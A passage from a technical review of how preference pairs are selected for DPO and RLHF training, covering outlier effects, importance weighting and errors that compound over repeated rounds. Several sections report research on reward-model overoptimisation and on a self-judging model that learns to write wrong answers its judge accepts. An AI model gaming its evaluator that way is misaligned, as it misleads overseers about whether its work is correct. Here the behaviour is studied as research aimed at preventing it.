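A selection rule can also waste labels on examples that the model cannot learn. Dasgupta and Hsu mention a simple case involving their own method, which groups similar points into clusters and samples more often from clusters with mixed labels. Suppose that 5% of the labels in one half of the data differ from that half's majority, while the labels in the other half are evenly split. The method then samples ten times as often from the evenly split half. If further clustering cannot find a pattern in the labels there, random sampling does better.

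Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found the same problem on a large scale in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. They compared random sampling with seven active learning methods, using five models and four datasets of about 4,000 to 943,000 questions. The active methods favoured examples that the model was uncertain about, that several versions of it disagreed on, or that were unlike those already labelled. None of the seven consistently beat random sampling, and some did worse.

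To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 of these from each of the two largest datasets, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some required reading text in the image ("What is the first word on the black car?"), some required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning, and some were too vague to have a single answer, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. Wrong labels were too rare to explain the low confidence. Karamcheti and colleagues call such groups collective outliers.

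The active methods picked many of these questions early and chose easier ones only as these ran low. A model that cannot read text remains uncertain about such questions however many it sees, so a rule that selects uncertain examples keeps choosing them. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, starting with the questions with the lowest combination of confidence and variability, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random sampling. Removing 25% or 10% gave smaller gains. These results are good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but removing them is not a practical remedy because finding them required labels for the whole pool.

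These questions should rank low on Mindermann and colleagues' reducible loss, because a second model with the same limitations could not predict their labels either. Selecting by this loss would also exclude questions that a more capable model could learn.

### What carries over to preference pairs

In preference training, both the policy and the reward model can be misspecified. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses misspecified policies. A policy with a limited number of parameters can produce only some patterns of implicit rewards, and DPO finds the one closest to the true reward. The closest pattern depends on how often each pair appears in the data, so DPO can reverse preferences or lower the average reward even with unlimited labels generated from the true reward. Selection changes these frequencies, so the result applies directly to selected data.

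Gap selection could cause such a reversal even with a perfect reward model. Suppose people prefer the longer answer on 70% of prompts and the shorter one on 30%, always with a true margin of 1, and the policy can learn only one length preference for all prompts. DPO training on all the pairs gives the policy an implicit margin of 0.85 in favour of longer answers, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. The gap is then 0.15 where people prefer the longer answer and 1.85 where they prefer the shorter one, so the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps all have a shorter preferred answer. Further training on only those pairs would teach the policy to prefer short answers everywhere, which is wrong for 70% of prompts, even though every label is correct. M_AP would not cause this shift, because it scores all the pairs equally here.

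A real policy can learn different preferences for different kinds of prompts, so the effect should be weaker. But Sugiyama's simulation shows that a small misspecification can cancel the benefit of selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests selection during online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new answers as it trains. Its method first picks pairs the policy is uncertain about, then filters them by reward margin. The method had difficulty improving on random selection with the same budget.

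The theory also applies directly to a reward model fitted to human labels on selected pairs. With fixed features, the Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, which Bach's analysis covers. The gamble experiment by Sloman and colleagues simulates the same task, using a model that omits a real feature of human choice. In both cases, the labels come from the people, real or simulated, whose preferences the model is meant to learn.

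The theorems assume such labels. They allow for random noise and for training inputs that differ from the population, but the relation between input and label must be the same in the training data as in the population. When a reward model labels the pairs, this relation changes wherever the reward model has a systematic error. Like the convergence theorem of Huang and colleagues, the theorems then describe how closely the policy matches the reward model, not how closely it matches people's preferences.

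In the line example, suppose a faulty labeller returns x instead of x². The model y = ax then fits the labels perfectly with a slope of 1, whichever points the learner selects. Relative to the labels, there is no misspecification or estimation error. But relative to x², the error is 0.033, which is worse than the 0.026 that came from selection with correct labels. A more representative sample would not reduce the 0.033 error.

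The findings on collective outliers apply by analogy to preference data. A pair that the policy cannot learn keeps a small implicit margin, so M+ and M_AP continue to rank it highly if its explicit margin is large. This argument does not depend on who supplied the labels. But Karamcheti and colleagues studied repeated selection with human answers, and nobody has shown that there are large groups of preference pairs that language model policies cannot learn.

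The counterpart to Dasgupta and Hsu's overlooked group is the set of prompts where the policy and the reward model share a mistake, so no large gap appears. This match is also only approximate, because an active learner that happened to sample the overlooked group would receive a correct label and could move its threshold, while the reward model would repeat the mistake when labeling one of these prompts.

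## Can weighting the selected pairs correct the bias?

When the labels are right, the standard way to correct a skewed sample is to give less weight to examples that were more likely to be selected, which restores the proportions of the population. This can also work for pairs selected by their reward gap, provided every pair had some chance of being selected, which is not the case with a fixed cut-off. But weighting does not change any label, so at best it returns the reward model's mistakes to the share they had before selection.

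### One over the chance of selection

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on each of the 80 easy examples in a pool and a loss of 3 on each of the 20 hard ones. The average loss is 1.4. A selection rule keeps each easy example with probability 0.1 and each hard one with probability 0.5. That leaves about 8 easy and 10 hard examples, whose average loss is 2.1. The importance weight is one over the probability of selection, so it is 10 for an easy example and 2 for a hard one. With these weights, the 8 easy examples count as 80 and the 10 hard ones as 20, and the weighted average is 1.4 again.

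The same holds for any selection probabilities above zero. An example with loss L and selection probability p adds L/p to the weighted total when selected and nothing otherwise, so it adds L on average.

Weighting helps most when the model is misspecified, meaning that it can't fit the true relationship exactly. Suppose the line y = ax is fitted by least squares to points on the curve y = x², with half the points drawn evenly from the full range of x, 0 to 1, and half from between 0.9 and 1. The fitted slope is about 0.90 without weights. Weights that correct for the extra points near 1 bring it to about 0.75, the best slope for the full range.

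### Flipping a coin for each label

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built an active learner around this weight. Examples arrive one at a time. At step t the learner sets a probability p_t, flips a coin that lands heads with that probability, and asks for the label only if it does. The labelled example gets a weight of 1/p_t. After T examples, the estimated loss of a candidate model h is

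L_T(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Q_t/p_t) · (loss of h on example t),

where Q_t is 1 if the learner asked for the label and 0 if it did not. T counts every example that arrived, including those without labels.

If p_t never falls below some fixed minimum p_min, these estimates converge to the true losses. The learner then ends up with the best model in its class, even if no model in that class is exactly right. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example of points on a line, such a learner would occasionally query the overlooked group and find its mistake. In the worst case, however, the learner needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1.

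The savings come from choosing p_t well. Beygelzimer and colleagues keep every candidate model whose estimated loss is close to the lowest so far, and set p_t to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new example. This version does not need a p_min. If all the remaining candidates have the same loss on an example, it cannot help to choose between them, so the learner can safely ignore it.

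In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, the method did about as well as a learner trained on every label, while using fewer than a third of them. A simpler version based the probability of requesting a label on disagreement among ten decision trees, with a minimum of 0.1. On five standard datasets, it used 40–82% of the labels, and its error rate was at most 0.8 percentage points above that of a learner trained on all of them.

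### Drawing from a fixed pool

Preference pairs are usually drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights for this case. The simple weight no longer gives the right average, because each draw can represent only the examples still in the pool. The paper's first estimator, PURE (plain unbiased risk estimator), corrects this by adding the losses of the examples already drawn. PURE is right on average, but it gives early draws more weight than late ones without good reason. If 250 pairs are drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, the first counts about 1.25 times and the last about 0.75 times.

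Their second estimator, LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), removes this imbalance. It multiplies the loss of the example drawn at step m by

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1)

and averages the results over all the draws. The parts of the formula have the following meanings:

- N is the size of the pool and M is the total number of draws.
- q_m is the probability with which the rule picked this example at step m.
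- N − m + 1 is the number of examples still available at that step. Multiplied by q_m, it shows how many times likelier the pick was than under a random draw. If the answer is one, the weight is 1.
- (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction as the draws use up the pool. When M equals N, every weight is 1, because a complete pool needs no correction.

On the first of 50 draws from a pool of 1,000, an example gets a weight of 0.29 if it was four times as likely to be picked as under random drawing, and 1.48 if it was two thirds as likely.

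Weighting often makes an estimate noisier, but Farquhar and colleagues show that a good selection rule can make the weighted estimate more precise. The ideal rule draws examples in proportion to their loss. Examples with a high loss then get a low weight, the two cancel, and the estimate matches the pool's average exactly after any number of draws. Active learners cannot use this rule because the loss depends on a label they do not have yet, but the loss can be computed if a reward model has already labelled the pool. However, the DPO loss is highest where the policy contradicts the label, so the rule that best estimates this loss would also draw many reversed labels.

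### What a fixed cut-off leaves out

These methods require every example to have some chance of selection, except those that cannot affect the choice of model. A fixed top 40%, as in the main experiment of Huang and colleagues, breaks this condition. Pairs above the cut-off have a selection probability of 1, so their weights are all 1 and correct nothing. The other pairs have a probability of zero, and weighting the selected pairs cannot make up for their absence. Farquhar and colleagues calculate that the resulting estimate is too low by the total loss of the ignored examples divided by N. If a rule ignores 600 of 1,000 pairs and their average loss is 0.5, the estimate is too low by 0.3.

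Adding randomness to the selection restores the condition. One option is to draw at random with a small probability ε at each step and follow the selection rule the rest of the time. Another is to turn the scores into selection probabilities with a softmax function, which favours high scores but gives every example some chance of being selected.

For a single batch, a developer could keep each of the top 400 pairs with a probability of 0.85 and each of the other 600 with a probability of 0.1. This gives about 340 high-ranked and 60 low-ranked pairs, with weights of 1.18 and 10. The total is still 400, but the 60 low-ranked pairs now stand for 600, so chance differences between them matter a great deal. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

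(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is about 155.

A developer may also have little reason to want this correction. An active learner uses weights to estimate the loss over the whole pool without labelling all of it. In gap selection, the reward model has already labelled the whole pool, so a developer who wants to minimise the average loss over it can train on all of it, or on a random sample, without weights. Correct weights also cancel the emphasis on large gaps that the selection was meant to create. The remaining benefit is a possible gain in precision, if the selection rule favours the pairs that contribute most to the training updates.

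### Why the correction can fail in neural networks

Even with correct labels, the weights may not help a language model. Farquhar and colleagues first tested them on linear regression, with a pool of 101 points in three clusters, one with only five points. The selection rule favoured points far from those already chosen, so it sampled the small cluster too often. Training with the weights brought the test loss close to the best possible after a few points.

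They then trained a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its parameters, to recognise handwritten digits. The classes were very uneven in size, and 10% of the training labels were random. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without making the estimate noisier, but the networks trained with them were slightly worse. In tests with pictures of clothing, a different kind of network and evenly sized classes, training with weights gave results similar to or slightly worse than training without them.

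Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias, overfitting. Active learning picks hard examples, so the loss on the selected sample is higher than in the population. Overfitting has the opposite effect, because a trained model does better on its training examples than on new ones. A linear model with few parameters overfits little, so removing the selection bias helps. In the digit network, the two biases were about equally large and partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias exposed the bias from overfitting.

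Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a type of network that overfits less. If the explanation were right, the weights should have lowered this network's test loss, but they made no difference. Murray and colleagues propose that the weights remove bias but add about as much variance. They also argue that overfitting is part of the variance and so cannot cancel a bias. Their result is good evidence that cancellation is not the full explanation, but they did not test their own explanation directly.

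Weights may also have little lasting effect in a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the differently weighted networks classified about the same share of images as dogs. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Weights determine where a misspecified model makes its unavoidable errors, but a network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, but the strength of the penalty then influences how much the weights matter. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in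 *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of the fading, and the experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced it.

DPO on fixed labels resembles the cat and dog experiment because its loss keeps falling as the implicit margins grow. In a short training run, the weights should still affect what the policy learns. In a long one, a policy that can fit every pair will also fit the reversed labels, even those with small weights. None of these studies trained a language model on preference pairs, so we don't know how quickly the weights' effect fades in that setting.

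Weights are more dependable for evaluating a model than for training one, because a model that has finished training can no longer overfit to the examples used to evaluate it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for evaluation.

### Correct weights on wrong labels

So far the labels have been right, or wrong only at random. Now take a pool of 1,000 preference pairs in which the reward model has mislabelled 100. Suppose that the selection rule is six times as likely to draw each of these as it is to draw a correctly labelled pair. A rule that draws pairs in proportion to their DPO loss would do this if the policy had an implicit margin of about −2 on the mislabelled pairs and 0.85 on the others. The mislabelled pairs then make up

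(100 × 6) / (100 × 6 + 900 × 1) = 40%

of the draws. Each of them is four times as likely as under random drawing, and each correct pair two thirds as likely, so the simple importance weights are 1/4 and 3/2. The developer can compute them from the selection probabilities, without knowing which labels are wrong. The last two columns show what to expect from 50 draws.

| Pairs | Share of the pool | Share of the draws | Weight of each | Number in 50 draws | Total weight |
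|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 20 | 5 |
| Correctly labelled | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 30 | 45 |

The weights reduce the influence of the mislabelled pairs from 40% to 10%, the same as in a random sample. They also reduce the effective sample size from 50 to 50² / (20 × 0.25² + 30 × 1.5²), or about 36, which is 73% of the draws. A random sample of 50 pairs would avoid this loss of precision.

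Weighting has undone the concentration, but every mislabelled pair still trains the policy towards the answer people would reject. A weight of 0.25 makes the update smaller without changing its direction. Drawing more pairs does not help either, because the weighted sample converges to the full pool with the reward model's labels, errors included.

The 10% figure can also hide how unevenly the remaining damage is spread. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 prompts call for an admission of uncertainty, and that all 100 wrong labels are on these prompts. Weighting reduces the share of wrong labels among draws from this group from about 97% to 83%, the group's rate in the pool. With or without weighting, a policy that can treat these prompts separately from the rest will learn the wrong preference for them.

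Other weighting methods do address wrong labels, but they use different information. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every comparison that the model agrees with and adjusts only those it contradicts. When 10–30% of the labels were flipped, it mostly adjusted the flipped ones. But if the model shares the reward model's errors, it may agree with wrong labels, which then keep full weight. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) weights each training pair to remove a reward model's reliance on surface features, using estimates of how each pair affects the loss on a separate benchmark. The benchmark provides information about errors that a selection probability does not.

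### Reweighting human labels as the policy moves

Importance weights make more sense when the labels come from people and the problem is that the labelled answers have become unrepresentative. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies them to the reward model instead of the policy. Developers typically fit a reward model to answers written by the starting policy. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like those, and the reward model's scores become less accurate. A misspecified reward model has to make errors somewhere, and it is better if they fall on answers the policy no longer gives.

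Their method refits the reward model on the original labelled pairs, with each pair weighted by how much likelier the current policy is to write its two answers:

w = π(A) · π(B) / (π₀(A) · π₀(B)).

π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy. People's preference between A and B does not depend on which model wrote the answers, so it cancels out of the formula. In the worked pair from the first section, the log ratios were +4 and −2, which sum to 2, so the weight is e², or about 7.4. After refitting the reward model, Ackermann and colleagues continue training the policy and move the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy, where the new reward model should be more accurate. They then repeat the cycle without collecting new labels.

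Most of the experiments used a larger reward model instead of people to label the pairs and judge the final policies. On a summarisation task, the win rate against reference summaries after three rounds of the method was 9 to 28 points higher than with standard reinforcement learning, depending on the language model. The 28-point gain came from a case where standard reinforcement learning did worse than DPO. On a chatbot task, the gains were about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano labelled the pairs and judged the policies instead, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

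It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. In a breakdown with one training run per variant, most of the gain came without reweighting. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

The weights were also nearly equal. Probability ratios for whole answers can be very large, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns the weight of 7.4 into 1.002. Larger powers, up to 0.03, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. The breakdown does not include a reward model refitted with equal weights, which would have been a useful comparison.

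The method requires the probability that the starting policy would write each labelled answer. A developer who generated the answers can compute this, but someone who downloads a preference dataset with answers from many models often cannot. The ratio above is also no longer the right weight when answers are chosen by their scores. In the datasets of Meng and colleagues, for example, each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of five answers, so its probability also depends on the reward model.

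Language models satisfy the support condition in principle, because they give every possible answer a probability above zero, but in practice an answer that the starting policy almost never writes will not be in the data. If the labels came from a reward model, the refitted reward model would move closer to the labeling model's preferences, including the mistaken ones, on the policy's current answers.

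### Using one model's selection to train another

Developers sometimes select pairs with one model and train a different one, for example because the first is smaller and takes less compute. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) studies whether importance weights make a selected sample reusable, meaning that the second model does at least as well with it as with a random sample of the same size.

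The weights restore the population's proportions, but they cannot supply detail missing from the sample. In one test, two large groups of points lay side by side on a line, with a tiny group of the opposite class at each far end. A linear classifier cannot classify the tiny groups correctly, so it selected mostly points near the middle. A more flexible classifier could have learned the tiny groups, but the selected sample had few examples of them. At small sample sizes, the flexible classifier did worse with this weighted sample than with a random one.

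Large weights also caused problems. In another artificial dataset, sparse outliers surrounded two dense groups. The selection rule rarely picked an outlier, but when it did, the outlier's heavy weight could distort the second classifier. With a pool of 1,000 examples, the error was 3.7% for the selected sample and 2.3% for a random one.

On four existing datasets, some classifiers did better with another model's selection than with a random sample, and others did worse. Removing the weights helped in some cases and hurt in others. Van Tulder and Loog conclude that reusing a sample is guaranteed to work only between nearly identical models. For that guarantee, the selecting model must be able to represent everything the second model can, and its best solution must be one that the second model can also reach. A small policy that selects pairs for a larger one will usually fail the first condition.

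If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but reuse can still work. Deng and colleagues used a small model's margins to choose pairs for a larger model, and this worked without importance weights. The risk is probably greater for pairs that the small model has already learned or cannot learn, because its margins on those pairs may be a poor guide to what the larger model still needs to learn.

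## What happens to the mistakes over repeated rounds of training?

When selection fills one training set with wrong labels, the errors are concentrated, and a developer can undo this by drawing the next set at random. A reward model's error becomes entrenched over several rounds, as later training makes it harder to detect or correct. Concentrated errors can be easy to find because they produce large gaps, but those gaps may disappear once an error is entrenched.

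### Errors that the policy can and cannot learn

A reward model that overrates long answers makes a systematic mistake, which the policy can learn. In the worked pair, the explicit margin is 2.1, the true margin is −0.8 and the policy's margin is 0.6. If each round of training halves the gap between the explicit margin and the policy's margin, three rounds shrink it from 1.5 to 0.19 and raise the policy's margin to 1.9. The label is still wrong, but the pair now ranks near the bottom.

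Other mistakes have no pattern that the policy can learn, for example because the score depends on accidents of wording. The policy can memorise the labels of the pairs it trains on, but this does not help with new answers, because the reward model makes new mistakes of the same kind on them. If the policy writes fresh answers each round, as in the repeated experiments of Huang and colleagues, these mistakes keep producing large gaps.

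We can extend the simple model of the gap to track both kinds of error. Suppose the reward model's error, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, consists of a systematic part with a standard deviation of 0.4 and an independent, unlearnable part with a standard deviation of 0.3. The policy starts with three quarters of the true margin and none of the systematic error. In each round, it learns half of what remains of each. The table shows where the variance of the gaps comes from on new pairs, and how often the policy itself prefers the wrong answer.

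| Rounds completed | Truth not yet learned | Systematic error | Unlearnable error | Pairs the policy orders wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 51% | 29% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 27% | 62% | 7% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 87% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 11% |

After three rounds, nearly all the variance comes from errors that the policy cannot learn, so selecting pairs by the gap keeps choosing the ones with those errors. The systematic error accounts for all the policy's wrong preferences but only 3% of the variance. Searching the largest gaps for the reward model's mistakes would therefore mostly find ones that had not affected the policy.

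Random selection would lead to the same wrong preferences, because they come from the labels. Model-driven selection brings the policy to the reward model's margins faster at first, but once errors the policy can't learn fill the top of the ranking, they make up most of the pairs selected for training.

This second stage has a precedent in active learning. In tests by Karamcheti and colleagues, active methods kept picking unlearnable questions. Wrong labels were rare in those tests, but *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023) lists labelling errors among the causes of such hard-to-learn groups.

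### A fixed reward model

In the simplest loop, the same reward model labels the answers in every round. Nothing in this loop can correct its mistakes, and the policy's answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what such optimisation can achieve. Let M be the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model, K the KL divergence allowed between the trained policy and the starting one, σ the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

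σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit on K applies because a policy that stays close to one chosen without knowledge of the rewards cannot favour good answers very strongly. The limit on M applies because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers. About 2pM of these are relevant to a prompt, and the best of n normally distributed rewards is at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. The second limit is 3.9σ with 1,000 relevant comparisons (pM = 1,000) and only 4.5σ with 10,000.

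More rounds with the same reward model can increase K but do not change M. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation brings no guaranteed gain and may reduce the true reward. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in experiments where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" preferences and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation. They did not study selection or repeated rounds. Their comparisons also reflect the true reward, apart from random noise, so a labeller with systematic errors would do worse.

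### A reward model refitted on new answers

Developers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model before each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million. It used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, both to label answers to 1,000 prompts per round and to measure the policy's true progress.

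In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Refitting the reward model prevented this in later rounds when each round restarted from the original policy, and the reward model's scores moved closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Fitting the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than fitting on all the labels at the smaller size, but came closer at the larger one.

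Damage to the policy can outlast the reward error that caused it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of restarting from the original, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Refitting had corrected the reward model, but the policy's answers had become less varied, which left little for further training to improve. Interpolating between old and new policies allowed recovery on average, but not in the worst runs. This evidence is direct, although the models were very small.

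### Alignment collapse

Refitting creates another problem, because the policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for those of the refitted reward model, and J for the policy's objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. A small change in θ affects J in two ways:

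total change = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ/dθ).

The first term is the gradient that ordinary training follows, with the reward model held fixed. The second is the steering term, which ordinary training leaves out. It measures how a change in the policy's answers would alter the refitted reward model, and how that would in turn alter the policy's score.

A simplified version of the steering term shows what is lost. Let r be the reward model's score for an answer, U its true value, and G the squared length of the gradient of r, which measures how easily refitting changes the score. The correction to the score is then

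−(r − U) · G.

Suppose one answer has r = 3 and U = 1, and another has r = 2.5 and U = 2.5, with G = 0.5 for both. Ordinary training favors the first. The correction lowers the first answer's score to 2 and leaves the second's at 2.5, so the second now scores higher. A policy that took refitting into account would avoid the overrated answer because refitting would lower its score.

Without this correction, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, especially where the reward model had little training data. New labels then lower the scores of those answers, but by then the policy has moved on to others that the reward model does not yet score accurately.

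Even correct new feedback can strengthen an error. Suppose a linear reward model gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.1, although people do not care about length. An answer with correctness 2 and length 0.5 scores 2.05, but its true value is 4. Under the update rule in one of Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, refitting raises the weight of each feature in proportion to its amount in the answer. With a step size of 0.05, the weight on length rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. The policy now gets about twice as much reward for length, so the next round of data will contain more long answers.

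A reward model with more capacity can separate the two features better. Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a known true value, a 10-dimensional "answer" and a small neural network as the reward model. With two layers of 32 units, ordinary training first approached the best answer and then drifted away. With 256 units per layer, this drift largely disappeared. Keeping the 500 most recent examples instead of only the latest one did not reliably prevent the drift, but keeping the full history brought ordinary training close to the best answer. Wolf and colleagues also found an advantage in pooling all labels.

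Foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), a proposed remedy, adds a correction for the reward model's error to the policy's objective. The relaxed version needs the true value or preference. The lookahead version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed at its last update. If refitting has just lowered the score of a certain kind of answer, the reward model had probably overrated it.

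Gauthier and colleagues tried both on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short answers to one prompt and was trained on the one that scored highest, with or without the correction. They refit the reward model on preferences from a frozen copy of the starting model. They then used another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to compare the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

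| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the correction did not noticeably reduce their abilities. The result for the relaxed version is clear, but that version uses the frozen model when choosing an answer, which ordinary training does not, so some of its advantage may come from this extra information. The lookahead version is the one developers could use with human labels, but the evidence for it is weak. Its one-sided p-value is 0.029, which a two-sided test would roughly double, and all the training runs used the same random seed.

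Gauthier and colleagues study feedback loops rather than gap selection. Their policy trains on the answer with the highest score, and their reward model receives new outside labels at every step. If the reward model instead labelled its own training pairs, refitting would not correct its errors. The update to a margin depends on the predicted preference minus the labelled one. In the worked pair, the reward model predicts that people prefer its chosen answer 89% of the time, but they actually prefer it 31% of the time. With labels from people, the difference is +0.58 and refitting lowers the margin. If the reward model's own choice is treated as a certain label, the difference is 0.89 − 1 = −0.11 and refitting raises the margin above 2.1.

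### A policy that judges its own answers

Some methods have no separate reward model. If the policy's implicit reward supplies the labels instead, the explicit and implicit margins are equal, so the gap between them is always zero, even when the labels are wrong.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for training of this kind and defines the reward of an answer as its log probability under the current policy. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

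new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β),

where the current policy also serves as the reference. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the policy chooses between two answers and gives the correct one 60%, three rounds raise this to 69%, 84% and 96%. If it starts at 40%, the same three rounds lower it to 31%, 16% and 4%. The method makes the policy more decisive, which helps on questions where it already favours the better answer and entrenches the error on the others.

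A policy can also judge answers, as a language model judge does. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote four answers per problem, judged each without seeing the solution, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

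When Zhou kept the original judge and showed it only wrong answers, it accepted 65% of those from before training and about 90% of those from after, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the new mistakes. Llama's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's rose from 76% to 92%. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The judge's acceptance rate then tracked accuracy, which rose by 3 percentage points.

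This result required low accuracy, which Zhou produced deliberately by preventing the model from reasoning at length. The difference between the acceptance rate and the accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so an accurate policy has less room for this failure. With full reasoning, the model answered about 84% of questions correctly and the difference was 9 percentage points. In a replication with a larger Gemma model, the failure occurred in three of five runs.

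When the judge had to solve the problem before assessing the answer, it accepted 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when its instructions merely told it to recompute the result. Zhou's test requires a final answer that a program can match and a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first.

### Active selection against random pairs

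Some indirect evidence about gap selection comes from an experiment on repeated selection that uses a rule from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). The rule first selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its answers. Among pairs of answers to those prompts, it then selects the ones with the largest implicit margins in either direction, before any labels are collected. If the policy strongly favors the wrong answer in such a pair, the DPO update is large. In the original tests, with models of about a billion parameters and labels from GPT-4, the rule raised win rates by 1–6% on average over random selection.

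Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four policies: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The policies generated new answers throughout 625 steps of DPO, and a judge labelled the selected pairs. The judges included an old, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, the strong Skywork-Reward-V2, the safety-focused Beaver, and models of the GPT-5 family. The researchers measured each policy's win rate against its starting version, as scored by the judge, and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

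The table gives results for training on harmlessness, averaged over three runs. Each cell shows the win rate in percent, then the change in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

| Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 / −11.5 | 96.5 / −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 / −5.3 | 96.7 / −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 / −12.4 | 97.4 / −0.4 |
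| Beaver | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3 / −1.3 | 87.5 / −0.4 |
| Beaver | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2 / 0.0 | 60.5 / −0.6 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 / −9.6 | 75.9 / +0.1 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1 / +0.2 | 72.7 / −0.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 / +1.2 | 61.5 / +0.3 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6 / +0.3 | 72.7 / +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 / +0.1 | 78.5 / +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 / +0.5 | 66.4 / +0.7 |
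| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 / +0.3 | 65.1 / +0.8 |

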